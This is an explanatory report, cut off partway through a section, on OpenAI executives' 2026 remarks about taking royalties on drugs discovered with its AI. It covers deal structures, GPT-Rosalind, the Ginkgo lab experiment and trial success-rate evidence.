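# OpenAI's proposal to supply AI to drug companies for a share of royalties

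## What OpenAI's executives proposed

In January and February 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, each suggested that the company might in the future pay for the AI a drug company uses to discover a medicine. In return, OpenAI would take a share of the medicine's sales. Neither announced an offer, and Altman said OpenAI had no such partnership.

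Customers who pay OpenAI by subscription or usage owe the same amount whether or not their work succeeds. If OpenAI instead received a share of sales, its income from a project would depend on whether a drug reached patients many years later and how well it sold.

### Drug development and drug deals

Most drug projects start with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does, improve it through many rounds of chemistry and testing, and choose one version, called the drug candidate, to develop as a medicine. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks a regulator for permission to test the candidate in people.

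Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for the first signs that the drug helps patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials measure the benefit in large groups, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. They supply much of the evidence that the regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) uses to decide whether to approve the drug. When OpenAI announced its purchase of the drug-development software company Orchestra Bio in October 2026, it put the average time from discovery of a target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. Most candidates that enter trials fail.

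Drug companies often work with partners, who may bring a molecule, a research method or money, and their contracts can include four forms of payment. An upfront payment is due at signing, whether or not a drug results. A milestone payment is a fixed sum due only when the project reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of a trial or an approval. A royalty is a percentage of the product's sales. Equity is a shareholding in the company, which can rise in value long before any drug is on the market because investors value the company's prospects.

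These payments put the risk of failure on different parties. In a hypothetical case, a partner with a 2% royalty on a drug with annual sales of $1 billion would receive $20 million a year. If the drug failed in Phase 3, the partner would receive nothing, however good its own work was. If the drug company had paid the partner upfront instead, the drug company would have borne that loss.

Most versions of OpenAI's idea amount to what licensing specialists call a reach-through royalty, in which the supplier of a research tool claims a percentage of the final product's sales. The maker of a laboratory microscope, by contrast, has no claim on the medicines its customers discover with it.

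### The statements in order

The first statement came on 18 January, when Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argued that OpenAI's income should grow with the value its models deliver. She presented the company's pricing history as an application of that principle, starting with consumer subscriptions, then adding workplace subscriptions and usage-based charges, and more recently commerce and advertising. She expected new arrangements to appear in scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created," she wrote.

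That sentence covers several different kinds of contract. Under a licence, a customer could pay a fee or a share of sales for permission to use the technology. An agreement based on intellectual property (IP) might give OpenAI rights in what the customer invents, such as part of a patent. Under outcome-based pricing, OpenAI would charge only when the AI achieves an agreed result. For example, it might receive a fixed sum when a drug candidate enters trials, with no claim on the drug afterwards. Friar did not choose among these options or name a customer, price or date.

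Friar was more specific a day later, in the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), when the host asked how the company decides how much compute to buy. Compute is the capacity to train and run AI models, and it is the company's main expense. Friar listed the ways OpenAI hoped to pay for it, ending with drug discovery, which she described as "longer term". She imagined OpenAI licensing its technology to a company that goes on to discover a drug that sells well, in which case "we get a license portion of all its sales." She said this would appeal because OpenAI and its customer would want the same thing. She phrased the idea as a question about what OpenAI might do, and did not mention who would pay for the computing before the drug sold.

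On 21 January Friar joined executives of the investment firm BlackRock, the data-centre company CoreWeave and the Emirati AI group G42 on a panel at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), she again listed OpenAI's sources of income, and added that the company could ultimately do "some real value sharing". Value sharing is her term for OpenAI being paid out of the gains its customers make with its AI. She again used drug discovery as her example, and suggested that OpenAI could take "a license down the line to the drug that is discovered" and treat that "as a way to pay for it".

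On the podcast, the proposal was for OpenAI to license its technology to the drug company and collect part of the sales. Two days later at Davos, Friar described OpenAI receiving a licence to the drug instead. Taken literally, that would be permission to make or sell the drug, but nothing else in her remarks suggests that OpenAI wants to manufacture medicines. She probably meant the same share of sales, although the two arrangements would require very different contracts.

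The Information, a technology publication founded by the panel's moderator, Jessica Lessin, reported the exchange under the headline "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries". The headline presented Friar's "what if" as a plan and extended her example from one industry to customers in general. Other reports went further and said OpenAI would claim a share of discoveries by individual users, entrepreneurs and scientists.

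Kevin Weil of OpenAI rejected that reading on the social network X, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said Friar had been referring to interest OpenAI had heard from large organisations, which he did not name, in licensing or partnerships based on intellectual property. OpenAI was open to exploring such arrangements, he said, but "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and "not something that would impact individual users". A chemist who found a promising molecule with an ordinary ChatGPT account would therefore owe OpenAI only the subscription fee.

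Altman discussed the idea on 3 February with Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, at Cisco's AI Summit in San Francisco. He imagined OpenAI spending billions of dollars on inference (running a trained model to produce answers) to cure diseases. Mobile World Live's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities* quotes his proposal most fully. OpenAI might explore partnerships "where we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company", he said, "and then kind of get some royalty on it". He added, "This is not something we're doing now", but he thought frontier science would need so much capital that "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some ...". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* also reports, as most other coverage did not, that Altman had in mind work too expensive for customers to pay for alone.

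Friar's spoken remarks come from transcripts. The podcast transcript is machine-generated and misspells her surname, but the passage on drug sales is clear enough. The evidence for Altman's wording is weaker. Cisco's *Frontier Models & AI*, the page for the recorded session, has no transcript, so his words on royalties come from reporters' accounts. Those accounts are consistent. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) quotes the phrase "get some royalty" and includes his statement that no such partnerships existed, while PYMNTS and Mobile World Live give identical wording for his sentence about being an investor. A summary of the talk, Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026), also links the royalty to spending billions on inference for a single disease.

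The best-known criticism appeared the next day on the news site Semafor. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) described the idea as giving biotech companies OpenAI's software for free "in exchange for royalties on any drugs they might develop". He argued that it would fail, mainly because clinical trials, not the discovery of drug candidates, hold medicine back. As a counterpoint, he included Altman's remark about acting as an investor.

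### Four versions of the trade

By early February readers could have come away with any of four proposals, depending on where they had read about it.

| Version | Source | Who would bear the compute cost | What OpenAI would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free software for a royalty | Albergotti | OpenAI | A royalty on any drug the customer develops |
| Very large inference spending for a royalty | Altman, in Mobile World Live | OpenAI, "in partnership with the drug company" | "Some royalty" |
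| A licensed portion of sales | Friar, on the OpenAI Podcast and at Davos | Unstated on the podcast; at Davos, by implication, OpenAI until the drug sells | Part of the drug's sales, or a licence to the drug |
| An investment in the company | Bloomberg's paraphrase of Altman | The company, out of the money invested, unless OpenAI invests in the form of compute | Shares, possibly with a royalty as well |

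Albergotti's version of the proposal and Altman's differ mostly in scale. Free software suggests accounts for a company's scientists, which cost OpenAI little and which the company could easily buy itself. Altman was talking about billions of dollars. At Davos, Friar said that the cost of a million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, had fallen from about $33 with GPT-4 to nine cents with one of OpenAI's small models. At nine cents, a billion dollars would pay for some eleven quadrillion tokens, far more than a team of chemists could use by asking questions. Altman presumably meant running larger and more expensive models at great length on one disease, which would be closer to project finance than to giving a drug company a free program. Albergotti compared the deal to a novelist paying royalties for a word processor, which fits free accounts for scientists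 much better than it fits Altman's version.

Altman's wording leaves some doubt about how the cost would be split. "We pay for that cost" implies that OpenAI would pay, but "in partnership with the drug company" could mean that the two would share it. Bloomberg took him to mean that OpenAI could cover the cost of using its models. Even then, the drug company would still have to fund the laboratory work and trials, since Altman offered to pay for inference and did not mention other costs.

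Friar's version is the least clear, because her podcast remarks fit two different arrangements. In the first, the drug company pays OpenAI's usual charges plus a portion of sales. OpenAI then risks very little, and the royalty is in effect a price rise for successful customers only. In the second, the portion of sales replaces the usual charges, so OpenAI recovers its computing costs only if a drug succeeds. At Davos she described the licence as "a way to pay for it", which suggests the second.

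The idea that OpenAI would invest in companies comes largely from paraphrase. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might consider "investing in or subsidizing" firms that make heavy use of its models. *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, turned this into a plan to invest directly in pharmaceutical firms, cover computing costs and receive a share of discoveries. In his quoted remarks, Altman does not mention equity. He spoke of being an investor in some cases of scientific discovery and receiving a royalty, which could describe funding a project without buying part of the company that runs it.

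The choice would matter a great deal to OpenAI because a shareholder owns part of everything a company does, including drugs in which AI played no role, and may be able to sell out years before an approval. The holder of a royalty on one drug has to wait for that drug or sell the royalty at a discount. OpenAI already holds equity in Chai Discovery, a start-up that began in OpenAI's offices and designs drug molecules with AI, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in October in *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽* (2026). Chai sells access to its models and has no drug programmes of its own, so OpenAI's stake is in a software business, which is quite different from the royalty Altman described.

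### The missing terms

Nobody at OpenAI gave a royalty rate or range, and Friar and Altman didn't say how long payments would last. Drug royalties commonly run until the relevant patents expire or for a set number of years after launch. For a successful medicine, the choice between the two can be worth more than an extra percentage point on the rate. Friar's phrase "all its sales" suggests that OpenAI would want a share of worldwide revenue from the first sale, but she was improvising an example on a podcast, so the phrase is weak evidence of a negotiating position.

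The largest gap concerns which drugs OpenAI would earn royalties on. A company might use OpenAI's models to summarise research on fifty targets, to design molecules against five of them, and to draft trial documents for a medicine its chemists found ten years ago. Albergotti's wording would give OpenAI a royalty on any of that company's drugs that reached the market, including the old medicine. Friar's Davos example, a licence to "the drug that is discovered", would seem to cover only the five design projects, and perhaps only those where the model's own molecule became the candidate. Under Altman's version, the royalty would presumably apply to whatever project OpenAI had paid for, which is easier to write into a contract. Even then, the parties would have to settle what happens if the company's chemists later alter the molecule, or if the company drops the project and sells it.

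## What OpenAI supplies to drug companies

In return for a royalty, a drug company would get to use OpenAI's models and software that connects them to scientific data. OpenAI already supplies both to drug companies. The drug company would still do the laboratory work and run the trials, so OpenAI's contribution would be valuable only to the extent that it helps the company decide better or faster what to make and test.

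### From the literature to the regulator

Suppose a company is looking for a treatment for an inherited kidney disease. Its scientists would start with published research. A general-purpose language model can go through far more papers than a person could, collect what each one reports about the genes involved, and point out where the findings conflict. OpenAI's *Rosalind*, the product page for its life sciences tools, describes users combining papers with biological databases and their own results in this way. But a model working from text can't tell whether a published experiment would give the same result again, so the company would normally repeat the experiments behind the few findings its project depends on in a laboratory.

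The reading might leave twenty proteins that could serve as targets. The model can compare the evidence for each one, such as whether people with mutations in the gene develop the disease, whether kidney cells make the protein, and what else in the body relies on it. Scientists can then check the leading targets by switching the gene off in cells or animals. But a wrong choice often becomes clear only in Phase 2, when patients take a drug that blocks the protein as intended and don't get better. OpenAI has also argued that its GPT-5 Pro model can find new uses for FDA-approved drugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences*. A company that followed such a suggestion would skip much of the early chemistry, but it would still need to show that the drug works in the new disease.

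Once the company has a target, it needs a molecule that acts on that target. Chemists make a series of related compounds and learn how each change in structure affects potency, toxicity and the time the compound stays in the body. Improving one property often worsens another. A language model can compare the compounds, suggest the next change and propose a way to synthesise it. If the drug is a protein, the model can compare sequences and structures and suggest mutations. Specialised programs, such as those Chai Discovery sells, generate new molecular structures directly. A general-purpose model can operate these programs if the company has connected them. Nobody knows whether a suggested compound dissolves, reaches the kidney or damages the liver until someone has made and tested it.

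Models can also help plan those tests by proposing doses and control groups, looking for the fault in a procedure that keeps failing, and listing the assumptions behind a plan. People or robots then have to carry out the tests.

When the results come in, the model can check the quality of the data, run the statistics and suggest what to do next. One of OpenAI's demonstrations begins with records of tumour DNA from blood samples. The software picks out recurring mutations, focuses on one called KRAS G12C, retrieves what is known about existing inhibitors and resistance to them, and proposes options for follow-up work. The analysis is realistic, though drug developers already know this mutation well. A model can misinterpret an experiment when the cause of an odd result, such as a contaminated sample, isn't in the data it receives.

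Drug companies must submit long documents summarising existing data when they apply to begin trials and, later, to sell a drug. Language models are good at drafting these documents, and can also check that a dose or patient count in one matches the same figure in another. OpenAI's Rosalind page doesn't list regulatory writing among its uses, but a company could do this work with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. The company remains answerable to the regulator for what it submits, and drafting cannot replace a missing trial result.

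OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. When it launched its life sciences model, it told reporters that the software would synthesise evidence and generate hypotheses but would not replace expert judgment or real-world validation, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

### GPT-Rosalind

That model, GPT-Rosalind, came out on 16 April 2026, about ten weeks after Altman's remarks on royalties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among the organisations working with it. Approved customers can use the model in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, or in their own software through an API. OpenAI also released a free Codex plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and anyone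 can use it with OpenAI's ordinary models.

OpenAI's launch evaluations compared GPT-Rosalind with other models and with people. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks that includes finding papers and designing laboratory protocols, it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks. Its largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment. On BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data, it had the best result among models with published scores.

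Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI, supplied a harder test using unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model had to predict how sequences would function and then generate new ones. OpenAI compared it with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at prediction and around the 84th at generation. That is a strong result, but the best-of-ten score overstates how well the model would perform for a drug company, which would have no answer key and would have to test ten proposed sequences to find the best one.

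A June update to GPT-Rosalind combined GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using tools with further training in chemistry and genomics. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the updated model with GPT-5.5 on three of the company's own tests.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry, including potency, toxicity and synthesis | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
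| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench | Effects of changes to real laboratory protocols | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

The specialised model did better on all three tests, but its lead was small in chemistry and genomics, where both models failed most of the test. Its lead was larger on laboratory protocols. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026) cautions against reading these percentages as success rates for drug research, or comparing the tests' difficulty. None of the tests followed a compound into animals or patients.

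OpenAI's product page advertises a much larger number for GeneBench, a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". Dividing the higher score in the June figures by the smaller number of tokens gives almost exactly the same increase. Accuracy rose by about 6%, and the rest of the improvement is a saving in computing. Under normal pricing, the customer would get that saving. If OpenAI paid for the computing in exchange for a royalty, OpenAI would get it, and the drug company would benefit mainly from the better answers.

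These scores are for a model that OpenAI has since updated. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a newer version. The addendum covers the same areas of medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, as well as tests of biological and chemical risk. These tests include virology troubleshooting and the packaging of AAV capsids, the virus shells that carry many gene therapies into cells. A gene-therapy company would want a model that is good at predicting capsid packaging, but the same ability could help someone modify a harmful virus.

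OpenAI therefore restricts who can use GPT-Rosalind. An organisation has to pass a review showing that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and limits access to approved staff in a secure system. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. In the June update, OpenAI opened the programme to organisations worldwide and offered a workspace it manages to those without a business account. On 11 September it ended the preview period and announced that published per-token prices would apply from 5 October. According to Wallstreetcn, customers with API access may use the model only for approved internal research and may not build it into products for others. Wallstreetcn also reported that the price list included a second model, "gpt-rosalind-discovery", at the same price. The name led to speculation that the model was made for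 drug discovery, but OpenAI had not said what it was for.

OpenAI learns from the review which organisations have access, but not which of their drugs the model helped to discover. The June tools record the data and steps behind an analysis, and a royalty contract could require the drug company to keep those records. The records would show that a team had used the model on a project, but they would be less help in deciding whether the team would have chosen the same molecule without it.

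### The Ginkgo Bioworks experiment

OpenAI published a more demanding demonstration on 5 February 2026, two days after Altman spoke at Cisco's summit. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company with a laboratory that customers can run remotely. GPT-5 designed thousands of experiments for robots to carry out.

The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. In this technique, researchers make a protein outside living cells by mixing DNA instructions with the contents of broken-up bacteria (the lysate), salts, sugars and other ingredients. It lets scientists make and test proteins quickly, which helps in the early search for protein drugs. The best mixture is hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used a green fluorescent protein as their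 test case because its brightness shows how much protein each mixture has produced.

GPT-5 wrote recipes for reactions to be run in plastic plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, repeated four times, along with controls. Before the recipes went to the laboratory, a program checked that they used available ingredients in volumes the machines could dispense. The robots mixed the reactions, generally left them for 20 hours and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next plates. The team completed six rounds in six months.

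In the first round GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results to work from. It wrote in its notes that supposedly identical wells were giving very different readings, and staff changed several stock solutions to make the dispensing more precise. After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the lysate. For the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and a paper by Olsen and colleagues describing the cheapest recipe then known, and performance jumped.

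The project's cheapest recipe produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the recipe by Olsen and colleagues. It also made 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues use those totals for all the work over the six months, and count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds themselves.

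The whole 40% shouldn't be credited to GPT-5. The template, the lysate and the model's tools changed at about the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The $698 figure comes from results that another laboratory published using its own materials. The winning recipe reached its low cost in 2-millilitre tubes, the format Olsen and colleagues had used, in which the team tested recipes by hand. It made about ten times as much protein per litre in these tubes as in the robots' small wells.

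GPT-5 made a real contribution. Before it had access to the paper by Olsen and colleagues, it recommended several of the ingredients that made their recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume, and in the other, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in the wells.

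People still wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and fixed problems with the materials. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard laboratory gel and nine were detectable by another method. OpenAI acknowledges it has not yet shown that the result carries over to other proteins and other versions of the technique.

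The experiment shows how a drug company might use a model heavily in a part of research that suits it well. Each reaction was cheap and produced a single number, usually by the next day. Finding out whether a drug slows kidney disease may take years, and the patients differ from one another. Even if OpenAI paid for inference, as Altman has suggested it could, the drug company would still pay for ingredients and disposable supplies, which account for most of the cost of experiments in laboratories of this kind, according to Smith and colleagues. Those bills might grow as the model proposed more experiments.

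### Orchestra Bio

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose software helps drug companies manage development but does not design molecules. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes AI agents that monitor studies, track timelines and look for possible delays. OpenAI is moving Orchestra's staff and technology into Rosalind, now the name for all of OpenAI's life sciences models and tools.

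A drug programme involves many teams inside the company and contractors outside it, and OpenAI says they often work in systems that don't connect. Suppose a factory will deliver the drug for a Phase 2 trial six weeks late. The hospitals may have to postpone their first patients, which could delay a data review and then a meeting with the regulator. Orchestra's software shows how a change in one part of the programme affects the others. Its agents gather relevant information and possible responses, and scientists and programme leaders decide what to do, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026).

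This brings OpenAI closer to clinical trials, the stage that Albergotti considers the real obstacle. Better coordination could remove some of the waiting between steps, but it can't make an ineffective drug work or shorten the time doctors need to observe patients.

It would also make it harder to decide which drugs OpenAI should earn royalties on. If Orchestra's agents helped bring an older drug to market three months early, OpenAI would have added value without helping to discover the drug. A subscription or a fee for meeting a deadline would suit this kind of software better than a royalty. OpenAI disclosed neither the purchase price nor a release date for the combined tools.

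### Agreements with drug companies

OpenAI was working with drug companies well before its executives talked about royalties. Eli Lilly began working with it in 2024 to look for medicines against drug-resistant bacteria, according to Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI also had agreements with Moderna, and with the French drug maker Sanofi and the US company Formation Bio, before it signed one with Novo Nordisk in April 2026. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* describes these earlier deals only as efforts to speed up drug development.

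Moderna has since become a GPT-Rosalind customer. According to Euronews (2026), Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the model could combine complex data and turn the findings into plans for experiments, with "the potential to accelerate the pace of R&D". This is a customer's opinion, unsupported by a measurement of time saved or a drug candidate.

The agreement with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the broadest of the group as described. The companies announced it on 14 April, two days before GPT-Rosalind came out. It starts with pilot programmes in research and development, manufacturing and commercial operations, and Novo intends to extend AI throughout the company. In research, the aims are to analyse complex data, identify promising drug candidates and shorten development. By June, Novo was using GPT-Rosalind. Mishal Patel, who leads AI in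 its research division, described an "opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery, which suggests the work was still at an early stage.

Because the Novo deal came less than three months after Friar's remarks, The Daily Upside asked both companies whether it followed her licensing model. Neither replied, so the payment terms remain unknown. Companies often keep the prices in such contracts confidential, so their silence is not evidence of a royalty. A royalty on new drugs would be an odd way to pay for much of what the agreement covers, because better manufacturing or sales work would mostly benefit medicines that Novo already sells.

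None of these accounts of OpenAI's agreements confirms a royalty deal with a drug company, or that OpenAI has taken shares in any of these companies or given them computing in return for future income. Altman's and Weil's statements that OpenAI had no such arrangements date from early 2026, before the Novo agreement, so they can't show what that contract contains. OpenAI's public payment terms are conventional, with a charge per token for GPT-Rosalind since October. OpenAI pays for some customers' use of the model under a plan it announced on 15 October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, but that plan is for academic laboratories.

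## Whether AI makes a drug more likely to be approved

Much of a royalty's value to OpenAI would depend on whether AI improves a candidate's chances in trials. Albergotti thinks it doesn't, and most of his case against the proposal rests on that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Drug candidates made with AI generally do better than others in Phase 1 trials.
2. They are no more likely than others to win FDA approval.
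3. So trials, rather than the discovery of candidates, hold medicine back.
4. The models that propose candidates are still very inaccurate, largely because the biological data available for training them are sparse and incomplete.
5. AI could also make trials cheaper to run, but the gains would be marginal.
6. A drug company therefore has little reason to give up part of its sales in return for AI.

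The claim that AI makes a drug more likely to be approved is the hardest to support. No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Hardly any have had time to reach a decision, so nobody can calculate their approval rate, and anyone making the claim has to infer it from results in the earlier phases.

### How often ordinary drugs succeed

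Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives standard success rates, based on records of drugs moving between phases from 2014 to 2023. Of the drugs that entered each phase, 47% got through Phase 1, 28% through Phase 2 and 55% through Phase 3. Of the drugs that companies submitted for approval, 92% reached the market. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, or about one approval for every fifteen drugs that enter Phase 1.

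That rate has been falling. It was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. It also varies by type of drug. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports 9.1% for biologics (medicines made by living cells, such as antibodies) and 5.7% for conventional small molecules. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that success rates calculated from one phase to the next can be biased. The 6.7% is best treated as a rough average, and a fair test of AI would compare drugs developed with it to others of the same type.

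### The Phase 1 advantage

Albergotti doesn't cite a source for the Phase 1 claim, but it probably goes back to *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). The study examined the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies, meaning companies built around AI, and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. It reported a Phase 1 success rate of 80–90%. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of AI in kidney disease, gives the counts behind the study's percentages as 21 of 24 drugs succeeding in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2.

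Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Phase 1 result. If each of the 24 drugs had the 47% chance in Norstella's figures, 21 successes would be almost impossible. But other estimates of the normal rate go higher. The cancer review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical range of 40–65%, and the FDA tells the public that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1. Even at 70%, 21 or more successes would happen only about one time in 25.

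The kinds of drugs in the sample are a more likely explanation. Jayatunga and colleagues counted new molecules and vaccines, but also old drugs for which AI had found a new use. Repurposed drugs have usually already been tested for safety in people. According to the cancer review, Bender and colleagues also object that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety or the way the body handles a drug are less common. A company that used no AI might also do well in Phase 1 if it chose such projects.

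Phase 1 success rates also depend on how success is defined. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed compound, had a good safety record in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. It is a success in a count of safe drugs but a failure in a count, such as Norstella's, of drugs that move on to Phase 2.

The Phase 2 figure is much weaker evidence in either direction, because it comes from only ten drugs. Four or more would succeed about 30% of the time if each had the ordinary 28% chance, and four or fewer would succeed about a quarter of the time even if AI doubled that chance. "Similar to the historical average" is a fair description of the 40% success rate, but the sample is too small to show whether AI has no effect in Phase 2 or doubles a drug's chance of success.

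The claim about approval doesn't follow from these results either. If AI drugs really passed Phase 1 more often and then did as well as other drugs in later phases, more of them would reach the market. The table shows the arithmetic, starting with Norstella's rates and substituting those from Jayatunga and colleagues' sample.

| Assumption | Chance of approval on entering Phase 1 | Phase 1 entrants per approval | Phase 2 entrants per approval | Phase 3 entrants per approval |
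|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates | 6.7% | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase 1 success of 87.5% | 12.4% | 8.1 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase 2 success of 40% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.7% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

On these figures, the Phase 1 advantage alone would nearly double a drug's chance of approval. Albergotti's claim would hold only if the advantage disappeared later. That could happen, because Phase 1 normally removes some drugs that would have failed later anyway, and if fewer drop out there, more may fail in Phase 2. But he doesn't make this argument, and the data aren't enough to settle it.

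The table also supports him in one respect. With better Phase 1 results, a company would need about seven fewer Phase 1 programmes for each approval, but it would still have to take about seven drugs into Phase 2 and two into Phase 3, where most of the money goes. A higher Phase 2 success rate would reduce the number of programmes needed in both Phase 1 and Phase 2.

### Newer evidence on success rates

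The most recent count comes from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, wrote in May of a "tantalizing benefit" for AI-enabled programmes. The IQVIA Institute describes this as early evidence of stronger success rates among emerging biopharma companies, which are smaller and newer. The finding is only moderate evidence against Albergotti, because "AI-enabled" is broader than "AI-discovered", and small companies that use AI may differ from those that don't in their funding, staff or choice of disease.

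Other assessments from the same year were less favourable. In July, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that AI drugs tended to do better in Phase 1 but might not keep that advantage. In August, *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and colleagues, 2026), a long critical assessment. It called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited", in the words of co-author David Shaywitz.

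All of this evidence concerns older AI. A drug with Phase 2 results by 2023 would generally have left the laboratory several years earlier, before language models could do useful chemistry. Its results are weak evidence about GPT-Rosalind or the protein-design programs of 2025 and 2026. Most candidates from those tools have not had time to reach Phase 2, so a drug company negotiating with OpenAI today would have to decide without the most relevant evidence.

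### Eroom's law

Albergotti supports his claim about trials with Eroom's law, which he describes as trial costs rising while success rates fall. Axios, in its article on OpenAI's lobbying, describes the law as research slowing because each generation of scientists has more to learn. The law was originally about the whole industry's productivity, and Jack Scannell and three colleagues set it out in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. From 1950, the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years, falling around eighty-fold in total. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips.

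Besides trials, Scannell and his colleagues blamed more cautious regulators and the need for a new medicine to improve on all the good ones already available, many of them now cheap. They also thought the industry had put too much faith in laboratory methods that test enormous numbers of compounds against a target. Those methods made one step of discovery vastly faster while the cost of each approved drug kept rising. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, applies the same history to AI, noting that the industry adopted recombinant proteins, genomics and high-throughput testing, each an important advance, with no obvious gain in overall productivity.

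The trend may already have changed, but this is disputed. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Scannell and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group, reported that the number of new drugs per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and begun to rise. Better genetic evidence about disease may partly explain the rise. A shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where trials can be smaller and prices higher, may also have contributed. To the extent that it did, the industry moved to easier problems without getting much better at solving the old ones.

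Later figures are mixed. Most of the fall in approval odds from 10.4% to 6.7% came after the supposed turning point. Roland reports that success rates held steady in 2025 while development times matched the longest of the past decade. Citeline (2026), which supplied the data behind Norstella's figures, reports that average trial success rose from 31% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. But those averages cover only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which excludes the areas where success is rarest. These findings are compatible, since approvals per dollar can rise while each candidate's odds fall, for example if companies test more candidates at a lower cost.

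Eroom's law is therefore good evidence that speeding up one part of discovery may not help much. Success rates by phase are better evidence of where drugs fail, and they show the largest loss in Phase 2. But calling the trial the bottleneck is a little misleading, since drugs often fail there because the wrong target was chosen years earlier. AI that improved the choice of target would be a discovery tool, but its benefits would appear in trials.

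### The most advanced drugs

Two drugs show how differently AI can contribute. The one closer to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it.

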